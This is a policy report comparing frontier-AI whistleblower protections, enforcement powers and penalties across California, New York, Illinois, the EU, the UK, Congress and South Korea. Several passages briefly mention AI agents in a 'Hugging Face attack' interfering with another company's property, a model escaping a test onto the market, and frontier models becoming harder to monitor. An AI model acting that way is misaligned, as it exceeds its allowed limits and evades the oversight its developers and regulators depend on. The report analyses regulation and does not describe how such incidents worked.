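No auditor checks whether a frontier developer in California or New York keeps its promises, so both states depend heavily on people inside the companies to report breaches. California protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks and any employee who reports a breach of the law, but not contractors. New York's RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, though the state's general labour law covers more people and more dangers than California's rules do. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

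Staff at the leading companies were complaining about whistleblower law before any of these statutes passed. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter objecting to broad confidentiality agreements. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were still legal.

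Internal warnings don't always work either. The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned that the company was not supervising its model tests closely enough, but that executives put the release schedule first (summarised in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Who can report what in California

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. The section protects a "covered employee" who reports a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. FindLaw's copy of the statute defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but doesn't have to be right.

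SB 53's whistleblower protections clearly cover someone who tests models for biological weapons risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the definition of a covered employee could also include anyone who works on information security, or could be limited to a few members of the safety team. The institute bases the broad reading on a version of the law that counted property loss from stolen model weights as a critical safety incident. The enacted text requires death or injury, but the argument still works because guarding the weights also reduces the risk of a theft that leads to injury.

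Other employees have to rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which protects anyone in any industry who reports a suspected breach of the law. SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to violate its own safety framework, so an accountant or a receptionist who learns of a violation can now report it with the same protection. The institute considers this increase in reportable issues the main success of SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

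An employee's job therefore affects their protection most when the danger breaks no law. In that case, even safety staff are protected only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The institute points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the casualty threshold, and expects that threshold to discourage people from speaking up. An employee who gets the number wrong can still be protected, but may struggle to show reasonable cause for any estimate when the risk is new.

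Contractors have no protection under either section. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, and contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. Developers hire them for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safety evaluations, so some will see a danger before permanent staff do. A contractor who works full-time for one developer might persuade a court that he is legally an employee.

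### Reporting channels, contracts and lawsuits in California

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The Attorney General also runs a hotline. These channels do not include OES, but any employee can report a breach of the law to OES under section 1102.5.

Neither section expressly protects employees who go to the press or the public. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". An employee who posted confidential evidence there could not rely on SB 53 for protection, even if the danger were imminent.

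A report to the Attorney General may also achieve little because, as the institute notes, the office has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 protects the employee's job in that case but makes no official responsible for dealing with the danger.

According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research service, developers may not adopt or enforce a contract or policy that prevents covered employees from making protected reports. They also may not make contracts that stop these employees from reporting breaches under the general law. An agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused could not lawfully stop a covered employee from warning the Attorney General, but it might still stop them from criticising the company in an interview.

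Each developer must tell covered employees about their rights. It can either post notices in the workplace and provide an equivalent for new and remote staff, or send a written notice every year that employees acknowledge. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. Officers and directors receive the reports and responses every quarter, unless a report accuses them of wrongdoing.

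An employee who believes in good faith that there is a danger can use this channel, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. A tester who sincerely reports a danger on thin evidence might therefore use the channel properly and still lose a lawsuit if the company works out who she is and demotes her. SB 53 doesn't expressly prohibit the company from trying to identify her, and identifying her may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel.

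The rules on proof help employees more. An employee who sues must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. This matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes.

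The court can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. Employees who win can recover their legal fees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says they can also claim damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts disputes over what relief is available. Section 1107.1 does not expressly provide for damages, but employees can probably claim them because it preserves remedies under other laws.

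Greenberg Traurig also mentions civil penalties of up to $1 million. That maximum applies to violations of SB 53's publication and reporting rules, while the institute puts the penalty for retaliation at $10,000. Such a sum is negligible for a large frontier developer, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

### Does the RAISE Act protect whistleblowers?

The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not protect whistleblowers. Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendment removed the section on employee protection. MultiState also lists whistleblower protection among the omissions, but dates its removal to an earlier amendment.

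Some summaries still describe such a protection. The National Law Review mentions a ban on retaliation against employees who report a risk of "critical harm", a term from the old text. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* says the amended Act itself protects employees, but Cooley's detailed comparison of the two versions is better evidence.

New York employees can instead use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry. It protects current and former employees, as well as individual contractors, who report a suspected breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. The person must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent and serious danger.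 From January 2027, section 740 will also cover reports of suspected RAISE Act breaches.

New York therefore lost less than it might seem when it dropped the RAISE Act's own whistleblower protection, but it still has no equivalent of California's anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates.

Illinois followed California in protecting safety staff and requiring large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel. Its general Whistleblower Act has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers since 2025, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct. An Illinois employee outside the safety team may therefore have protection that a Californian colleague lacks.

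### The EU's Whistleblower Directive

The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, in a provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so the details differ between countries. In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch warn that some countries may be slow to add AI Act breaches to their laws, and that the European Commission has found gaps in how several countries protect people from retaliation.

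The Directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. But the working relationship must be governed by EU law. A researcher in San Francisco on an American contract has no protection under the Directive for reporting a breach of the AI Act, and many of the people who know most about frontier models are in that position.

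Organisations with at least 50 employees must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can also go straight to a national authority. Unlike SB 53, the rules also let them go public if earlier reports have not led to proper action or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes someone who made a report must prove that the punishment was unrelated to it.

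The AI Office has an online reporting tool. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It should give feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The tool uses encryption, and few officials can see the reports. Koivula and Koch think reports to national authorities will probably receive the strongest legal protection, but the AI Office is the body that supervises frontier models.

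The Code of Practice adds a commitment to promote a healthy "risk culture". Its examples include informing workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. That information need not reveal a breach of the law. But companies make this commitment to the AI Office, and it does not give workers a new right to sue.

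### The UK and the US Congress

The UK has no whistleblower law specifically for AI, but the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers workers in all industries. It protects those who reasonably believe that their report is in the public interest and reveals, among other things, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. The legal obligation can be foreign, so someone in a developer's London office could be protected for reporting a breach of SB 53. The Act also voids contract terms that prevent protected reports. Reports to the employer or an officially designated body qualify for protection most easily, while reports to the press must meet stricter conditions.

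No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. It would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

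The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, says the bill could leave out evaluators contracted to test models and employees who report breaches of state AI law. The second gap would matter because the main American rules on frontier models are state laws. The protection in a House draft, the Great American AI Act, is narrower. It covers only reports of breaches of federal law or regulations related to AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

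Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. If neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals.

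### Three people with something to report

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU Code and employs people in each jurisdiction. A safety researcher on its staff and a self-employed red-teamer both learn that the company released a model without a biological weapons test that its published framework had promised. An engineer on a coding product finds that the model could help a criminal gang direct an attack on hospital computers, although in this case the company has followed its framework and broken no law. Each tells the appropriate authority. In the table, every law passed so far is treated as fully in force, including Illinois's framework duty, which starts in 2028.

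| Regime | Safety researcher | Contractor | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Protected | Not protected, unless legally an employee | Not protected |
| New York, general labour law | Protected | Protected | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Illinois | Protected | Probably not protected | Probably protected by the general law |
| EU | Protected if the omission seems to breach the AI Act | Same as the researcher | Protected only if she reasonably suspects a breach |
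| UK | Protected | Depends on the working arrangement | Protected |
| Grassley's bill, if passed | Protected if the omission also breaches federal law or leaves a serious danger unaddressed | Same as the researcher | Protected if the company fails to respond to the danger |

Moving to the safety team would hardly help the engineer in California. The gang would be directing the attack, so the attack probably falls outside the state's definition of catastrophic risk. Neither section would then protect her, even if she told only her own manager.

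Readers of the table may underestimate the engineer's chance of protection in the EU. Article 55 requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and under the Code, cyber offence is always one of them. If the company ignored her finding, she could reasonably suspect a breach, and the Directive would protect her even if an investigation later found none.

California has some reason to limit who is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that safety staff are well placed to judge risks, so their reports should be better informed. But that doesn't justify excluding a contractor hired to do the same tests. Nor does the fear of leaked trade secrets, since SB 53 protects reports to officials and colleagues, not to the public. California could adopt New York's rule for everyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors, and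 still keep its anonymous channel.

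## Who enforces each regime, with what penalties and from what date?

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the three American states, each state's Attorney General has to sue and can recover at most $1 million to $3 million per violation. For a very large company, the European maximum is therefore hundreds of times higher than the maximum for a single state violation.

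| Regime | Who imposes or seeks penalties | Maximum | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026; providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| California | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Attorney General; DFS office for filings and fees | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false filing | 1 January 2027 |
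| Illinois | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| UK testing by agreement | Nobody | None | Not applicable |

### The Commission's powers

Only the Commission can enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and it entrusts this work to the AI Office, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*. The office usually begins with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect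 AI models, block market access* (2026).

Losing access to the market could cost a company more than a fine. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, earns about €27 million a day there. If the Commission kept all its models off the market for 44 days, the developer would lose revenue about equal to the largest possible fine.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models on four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, not complying with a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model for an evaluation. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, so a company that took reasonable care and still missed a danger has a defence. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it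 respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one.

The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must also take account of commitments the provider made under a code of practice, but Article 101 doesn't specify whether these should raise or lower the fine. A signatory could argue that its commitments show good faith, while the Commission might treat a broken commitment as making the breach worse.

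Providers of general-purpose models had these duties for a year before the Commission could fine them. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the general-purpose duties and the power to fine as already in effect.

The starting date could matter for the Hugging Face attack, which happened three weeks before the Commission gained this power. If OpenAI's report was due by 26 July, as the Code suggests, and OpenAI missed that deadline, the company could argue that the Commission can't punish a failure from before 2 August. The Commission could reply that the duty already existed and that any failure to report that continued into August was still a breach.

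### What the states can punish

California can seek a penalty if a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is. OES receives the incident reports but can't fine anyone, and SB 53 gives the Attorney General no new investigative powers. He has to rely on general ones, such as the subpoena power he used on OpenAI in the autumn.

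The penalty clause doesn't mention intent or negligence. A company that forgot to send OES a summary could therefore be liable, although a court would probably treat the lapse as minor.

New York's penalties cover the same four failures. The March 2026 amendment cut the maximums to a tenth of those in the original Act, which were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. The law also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, such as a customer who misused its model. This defence should rarely affect the penalties, because they mostly concern documents and broken promises.

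The DFS office can impose its own, much smaller penalty. Under the New York State Senate's text, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies already operating there need to file by then. After a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. That comes to $365,000 a year, a small sum for a large developer. The Attorney General might also treat the missing statement as a missing document and seek up to $1 million.

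Developers also pay the office's costs in "pro rata shares", but the Act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. If five companies split an annual cost of $10 million equally, each would pay $2 million, twice the maximum penalty for a first violation. A company that fails to pay is liable for the unpaid amount.

The office could expand what the Attorney General can punish by making new rules. For example, if it required developers to submit their frameworks, failing to submit one would probably count as failing to transmit a required document. It seems less likely that the office could decide how safe a model must be, because the Act mentions only rules to implement its provisions and additional reporting or publication.

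Illinois copied New York's penalty amounts, and only its Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The state's emergency management agency runs the reporting system and issues guidance in consultation with the Attorney General, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists failure to obtain the annual audit as an additional ground for a penalty.

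The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden. A frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would become large on 1 January 2029, so its audit duty would start on 1 April. During 2027, Illinois can penalise a company for failing to report an incident but not for breaking its framework, because companies don't need a framework yet.

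None of the three laws lets members of the public sue for these violations. SB 53 does let employees sue if they suffer retaliation.

### The maximum for a company with €40 billion in turnover

A hypothetical developer that earned €40 billion last year and is subject to all four laws could be fined up to €1.2 billion in the EU, which is 3% of its turnover. Under the state laws, turnover above the $500 million threshold doesn't affect the penalty, and the maximum depends on how many violations the court finds.

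| Number of violations | EU | California | New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1.2 billion | $1 million | $1 million |
| 10 | €1.2 billion | $10 million | $28 million |
| 365 | €1.2 billion | $365 million | $1.093 billion |

The New York and Illinois figures are $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU column is for a single case covering all the violations, though the Commission could presumably bring a second case over separate conduct.

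If a euro is worth a dollar, the company earns $1 million in about 13 minutes and the European maximum of €1.2 billion in 11 days. To match that maximum, California would need to prove 1,200 violations and New York 401.

These figures are maximums, and Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate. But an EU fine of €120 million, a tenth of the maximum, would still be far more than a state could collect for a few violations.

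For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the EU's maximum fine is €15 million. A provider with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of it. The same company would face none of the main state penalties unless its affiliates' revenue took it over the states' revenue threshold.

### What counts as one violation?

None of the penalty clauses specifies how to count violations. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test every new model for biological weapons risks and to have a senior executive approve the results. If it then releases three models without doing either, and claims in each model's system card that it followed its framework, it is unclear how many violations it has committed.

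A lenient court might count two violations, one for failing to follow the framework and one for a misleading claim repeated three times. The maximum penalty would be $2 million in California and $4 million in New York. A stricter court might count nine violations, with two missed steps and one false statement for each of the three models. The maximum would then be $9 million in California and $25 million in New York.

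The text gives little support for counting each day that a required document is missing as a separate violation, though the Attorney General might want to do so. The penalty applies when a developer "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", which suggests one violation per document. New York's legislature set a daily penalty for missing disclosure statements and could have done the same for the other failures.

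Violations are similarly hard to count for misleading statements. The clause penalizes a developer that "makes a statement", so a false blog post with a million readers is probably one violation, while repeating the claim in ten interviews might be ten.

In New York and Illinois, it is also unclear whether a "subsequent" violation means any violation after the first or only one that follows a court's ruling on the first. On the second reading, the nine violations found by the stricter court would cost the company at most $9 million in New York too, because no court had ruled against it when it committed them.

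### Breaking one's own framework and breaking an outside standard

Most grounds for a state penalty are violations of rules that legislators wrote, such as the deadline for an incident report. A state can also penalize a company for violating the rules that the company wrote in its own safety framework.

Suppose two companies release models that could help a chemist make a nerve agent. One promised in its framework to run three tests for this danger but ran only two. The other promised only to consider whether testing was appropriate, decided it wasn't, and ran none. California could seek a penalty from the first company for breaking its framework, but would have trouble penalizing the second, even though the second was more careless.

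The EU's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies whatever a company has promised. The second company would be in more trouble under this duty because it had hardly assessed the risk. The first might still have broken the AI Act if its two tests were too few. If it had signed the Code, missing the other test would also break its commitment to implement its framework.

A specific promise is still easier to enforce than an outside standard. To enforce an outside standard, the Commission would have to establish how much testing was enough, probably against the company's experts, and then show at least negligence.

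An outside standard also needs a regulator who can check the facts. In an open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), The Future Society and other groups complain that the EU's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Without it, the AI Office could apply a strict standard to inaccurate information and clear a dangerous model.

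### Enforcement so far

California can impose SB 53 penalties only through a civil lawsuit, so a case would normally appear in court records, though the investigation before it could stay confidential. The state's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on general laws rather than SB 53. New York and Illinois can't enforce their frontier AI laws until January 2027.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after its powers took effect. According to Mondaq, one set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*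 (2026) gives more than 30 as the total for both sets.

The Commission didn't name the recipients at first, but by October OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly known to be among them, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. A request for information comes before any formal investigation, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called this one an investigation. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, still described investigations as a possible next step.

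On 6 November, the office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk says the Commission also wants information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

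Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the Office had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) doesn't specify which incidents the companies reported or whether they met the deadlines. Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Reporting deadlines can't help much in such cases, because they start only when a company becomes aware of an incident.

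Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October that people disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers say the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told the press that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

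The official's position is hard to find in the Act, since a model that breaks out of a test has not been offered to anyone. The Commission's guidelines support it better, because they cover models still in training that a company intends to sell. But the official seems to have given up part of that argument by exempting the testing phase.

The Commission was still gathering information in late November, and the open letter urged it to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. It may be able to fine a company before settling the dispute about testing, because an incomplete or misleading answer to a valid request is a separate ground for a fine of up to 3%. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have a strong reason to answer November's questions fully, which OpenAI allegedly did not do with California's subpoenas.

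## How do South Korea's safety duties compare with the European and American ones?

South Korea's AI Basic Act gives frontier developers duties much like the EU's, but fewer models meet its conditions and the maximum fine is about $20,000. When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the government said that no model in the world was covered, so the safety duties have probably had little practical effect so far.

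### Article 32 and its three conditions

Article 32 sets out the safety duties but leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, as Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, the same figure as in California and New York.

The decree adds two conditions, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), an article on the Korean news site ZDNet Korea. The system must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. Article 32 applies only to a system that meets all three conditions.

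These extra conditions narrow the Korean rule, whereas the EU's extra criteria mostly widen the EU rule by letting the European Commission designate models below the EU threshold. Korea's Article 32 does not cover a model below 10^26 FLOP, however dangerous it is, and may not cover one above that level either.

But Korea has no revenue test. The start-up described earlier, with a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model and $100 million in revenue, doesn't need a safety framework in California. In Korea it would have the same safety duties as Google if its model met the other two conditions.

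The Ministry of Science and ICT has drafted a notice on how to carry out these duties. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, commented on the draft in August. The draft counts all training-related computation, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but lets a company exclude computation that made no material contribution to the model's performance. A company that used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore fall below the threshold by showing that 2 × 10^25 FLOP went to training runs that didn't improve the model. BSA complains that the draft doesn't define a material contribution. It is unclear whether the ministry has since adopted the notice.

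### Did any model meet the conditions in 2026?

According to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the government believed in January that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. The government doesn't appear to have named a covered model since.

If the government meant that no model had reached 10^26 FLOP, the claim is doubtful. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses SB 53's definition of a frontier model and outside estimates of compute to identify places that host no frontier developer. It treats the US and China as the two countries that host them, which implies that developers there have passed the threshold.

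The government may instead have meant that no model met all three conditions. SBS News' *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* reports that officials also consider a model's design goals and level of risk. But the leading models presumably use the most advanced technology, so if this is what the government meant, officials must have thought that none of them threatened broad and serious harm. That view would be harder to defend after the Hugging Face attack in July.

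### What a covered developer must do

Article 32 requires a developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life. The developer must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of all this work to the Minister of Science and ICT.

Most of the detail comes from guidelines that the ministry released on the day the Act took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* describes them as a reference document that the ministry may revise. The guidelines don't bind companies, but they show how the ministry interprets the law.

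According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, developers should look for risks using research, past incidents and red-teaming, and update their written assessments every quarter under the decree and guidelines. The people who assess the risks should be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. Riskier cases need approval at a higher level. After adding safeguards, developers should repeat the assessment to check that they work.

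A South Korean developer has three months to submit its documents after determining that its system meets the criteria, and one month to send more if it discovers a new risk or a modification increases the existing risk. South Korea's guidelines are closer to the EU Code than to California's law, which only requires a company's framework to describe its approach to assessing risk. But they are much less specific about testing than the Code.

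The duties fall mainly on the company that trained the model, but another company can take them on by modifying it substantially. Eichen's examples include retraining at least a third of the parameters and building the model into a high-impact system. The EU also uses one third as its indicator, but measures compute instead of parameters.

BSA objects that a company whose fine-tuning pushes a model over the threshold would have to assess risks from the original training, which it didn't carry out and can't inspect. The original developer would have no duties under Article 32, because its own version was below the threshold. BSA wants the modifier's duties limited to the risks its changes create. That seems fair to the modifier, but nobody would then have to assess the original training, even though the modified model met all three conditions.

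### The domestic representative

A foreign AI company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a representative there if it is large enough. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US Commerce Department, lists three thresholds, any one of which is sufficient:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
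- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

The requirement can also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for disobeying an order. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google meet the criteria.

The duty to appoint a representative covers foreign AI companies generally, so it can apply to a company whose models all fall outside Article 32. Foreign frontier developers may notice this duty and the rules on labelling AI-generated material before the rest of the Act. The EU also requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, whatever their size, but California does not.

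### Korea, the EU and California on five points

South Korea's safety duties for frontier AI came after the EU's, which have applied since August 2025, and those in California's SB 53, which took effect three weeks before the Korean Act. Korean officials nevertheless described theirs as a world first, according to The Korea Herald.

| Point | South Korea | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | At least 10^26 FLOP, the most advanced technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate other models | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
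| Harm | Effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights, with no numerical minimum | Systemic risk, with no numerical minimum | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, by listed routes |
| Publication | Results go to the ministry | Signatories' full documents go to the AI Office; the public gets summaries where necessary | Developers publish transparency reports, and large ones also publish frameworks |
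| First incident report | 24 hours, under the guidelines | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won, for disobeying an order | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Korea's concept of harm is much closer to the EU's than to California's. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* reports that lawmakers introduced the safety duties with loss of control in mind, but the wording covers far more. BSA points out that fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include equality, privacy, free expression and property. A developer in Korea might therefore have to consider mass manipulation of voters or a $300 million power cut, neither of which meets California's definition of catastrophic risk.

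Korea's rules on what developers must publish differ most from California's. Article 32 requires developers to submit their results to the ministry but doesn't appear to require them to publish anything. Researchers and journalists in Korea will have to rely on documents that companies publish to comply with California's law or release voluntarily.

South Korea's deadline for a first incident report is the shortest of the three. A developer that learned of an incident at noon on 1 March would have to report it by noon on 2 March. If it filed then, it would have to report on its initial response by 9 March and submit a final report by 17 March covering the cause, the damage and a plan to prevent a repeat. The guidelines already set out this schedule, and the draft notice would make it binding. In California, the developer would have to file only one report, by 16 March.

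BSA says the 24-hour deadline is too short and out of line with foreign rules. It cites the EU deadlines for high-risk systems, which don't apply to frontier models, but the Code's deadlines are also longer than a day. BSA also says the draft doesn't specify whether the period starts when a company suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has occurred or confirms it. California's law doesn't specify this either.

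The draft's definition of a safety incident is also hard to apply. It covers cases in which an AI failure, or something similar, makes a risk materialise or seriously harms public safety. BSA fears that companies will report trivial errors, or will assess fewer risks so that they have less to report. It wants the definition limited to incidents that cause death, serious injury or major property damage.

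That would make the rule clearer but, as in California, would leave out most near misses. The draft may already exclude the theft of a model's weights, because a theft is not a failure of the AI and may harm no one at first. The draft fits the Hugging Face attack better, since the agents interfered with another company's property. Even so, OpenAI would have had to report the attack in Korea only if the Act covered its models and the incident had a sufficient connection with the country.

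### A $20,000 fine and the order that comes before it

A developer that neglects Article 32 doesn't face an immediate fine. According to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, Article 40 lets the ministry order a company to stop or correct a breach, and Article 43 lets it impose a fine of up to 30 million won if the company disobeys. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* also lists failing to tell users about AI and failing to appoint a representative among the breaches the law penalises, but not breaching the safety duties themselves.

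A company could therefore release a covered model without a risk assessment, do one only when ordered to, and pay no penalty. In the EU or California, correcting a breach later doesn't remove liability for it.

The Korea Herald converts 30 million won to $20,300. California's maximum penalty for one violation is about 50 times that amount. For the developer with €40 billion in turnover from the earlier example, the EU's maximum is about 59,000 times that amount, if a euro is worth a dollar. The order probably matters more than the fine, since a large company would not want to defy the government publicly in a market where it hopes to grow.

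The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least one year, which it can extend, so fines should not normally begin before 22 January 2027. According to the International Trade Administration, the ministry will generally postpone investigations as well, except where AI has caused serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Eichen notes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during the grace period, but may have little evidence for them without an investigation.

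### High-impact systems are a separate category

The Act also regulates "high-impact" AI, which it defines by how a system is used rather than how much compute went into training it. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists uses such as energy supply, medical devices, hiring, loan decisions, transport and the assessment of school pupils. To qualify, a system must also be one that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights.

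Article 32 contains the safety duty and Articles 33 to 35 deal with high-impact AI, according to the official English list of articles from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). The high-impact rules require a risk management plan, explanations of the system's results, protection for users, human oversight and records. They apply to both developers and businesses that use AI in their services.

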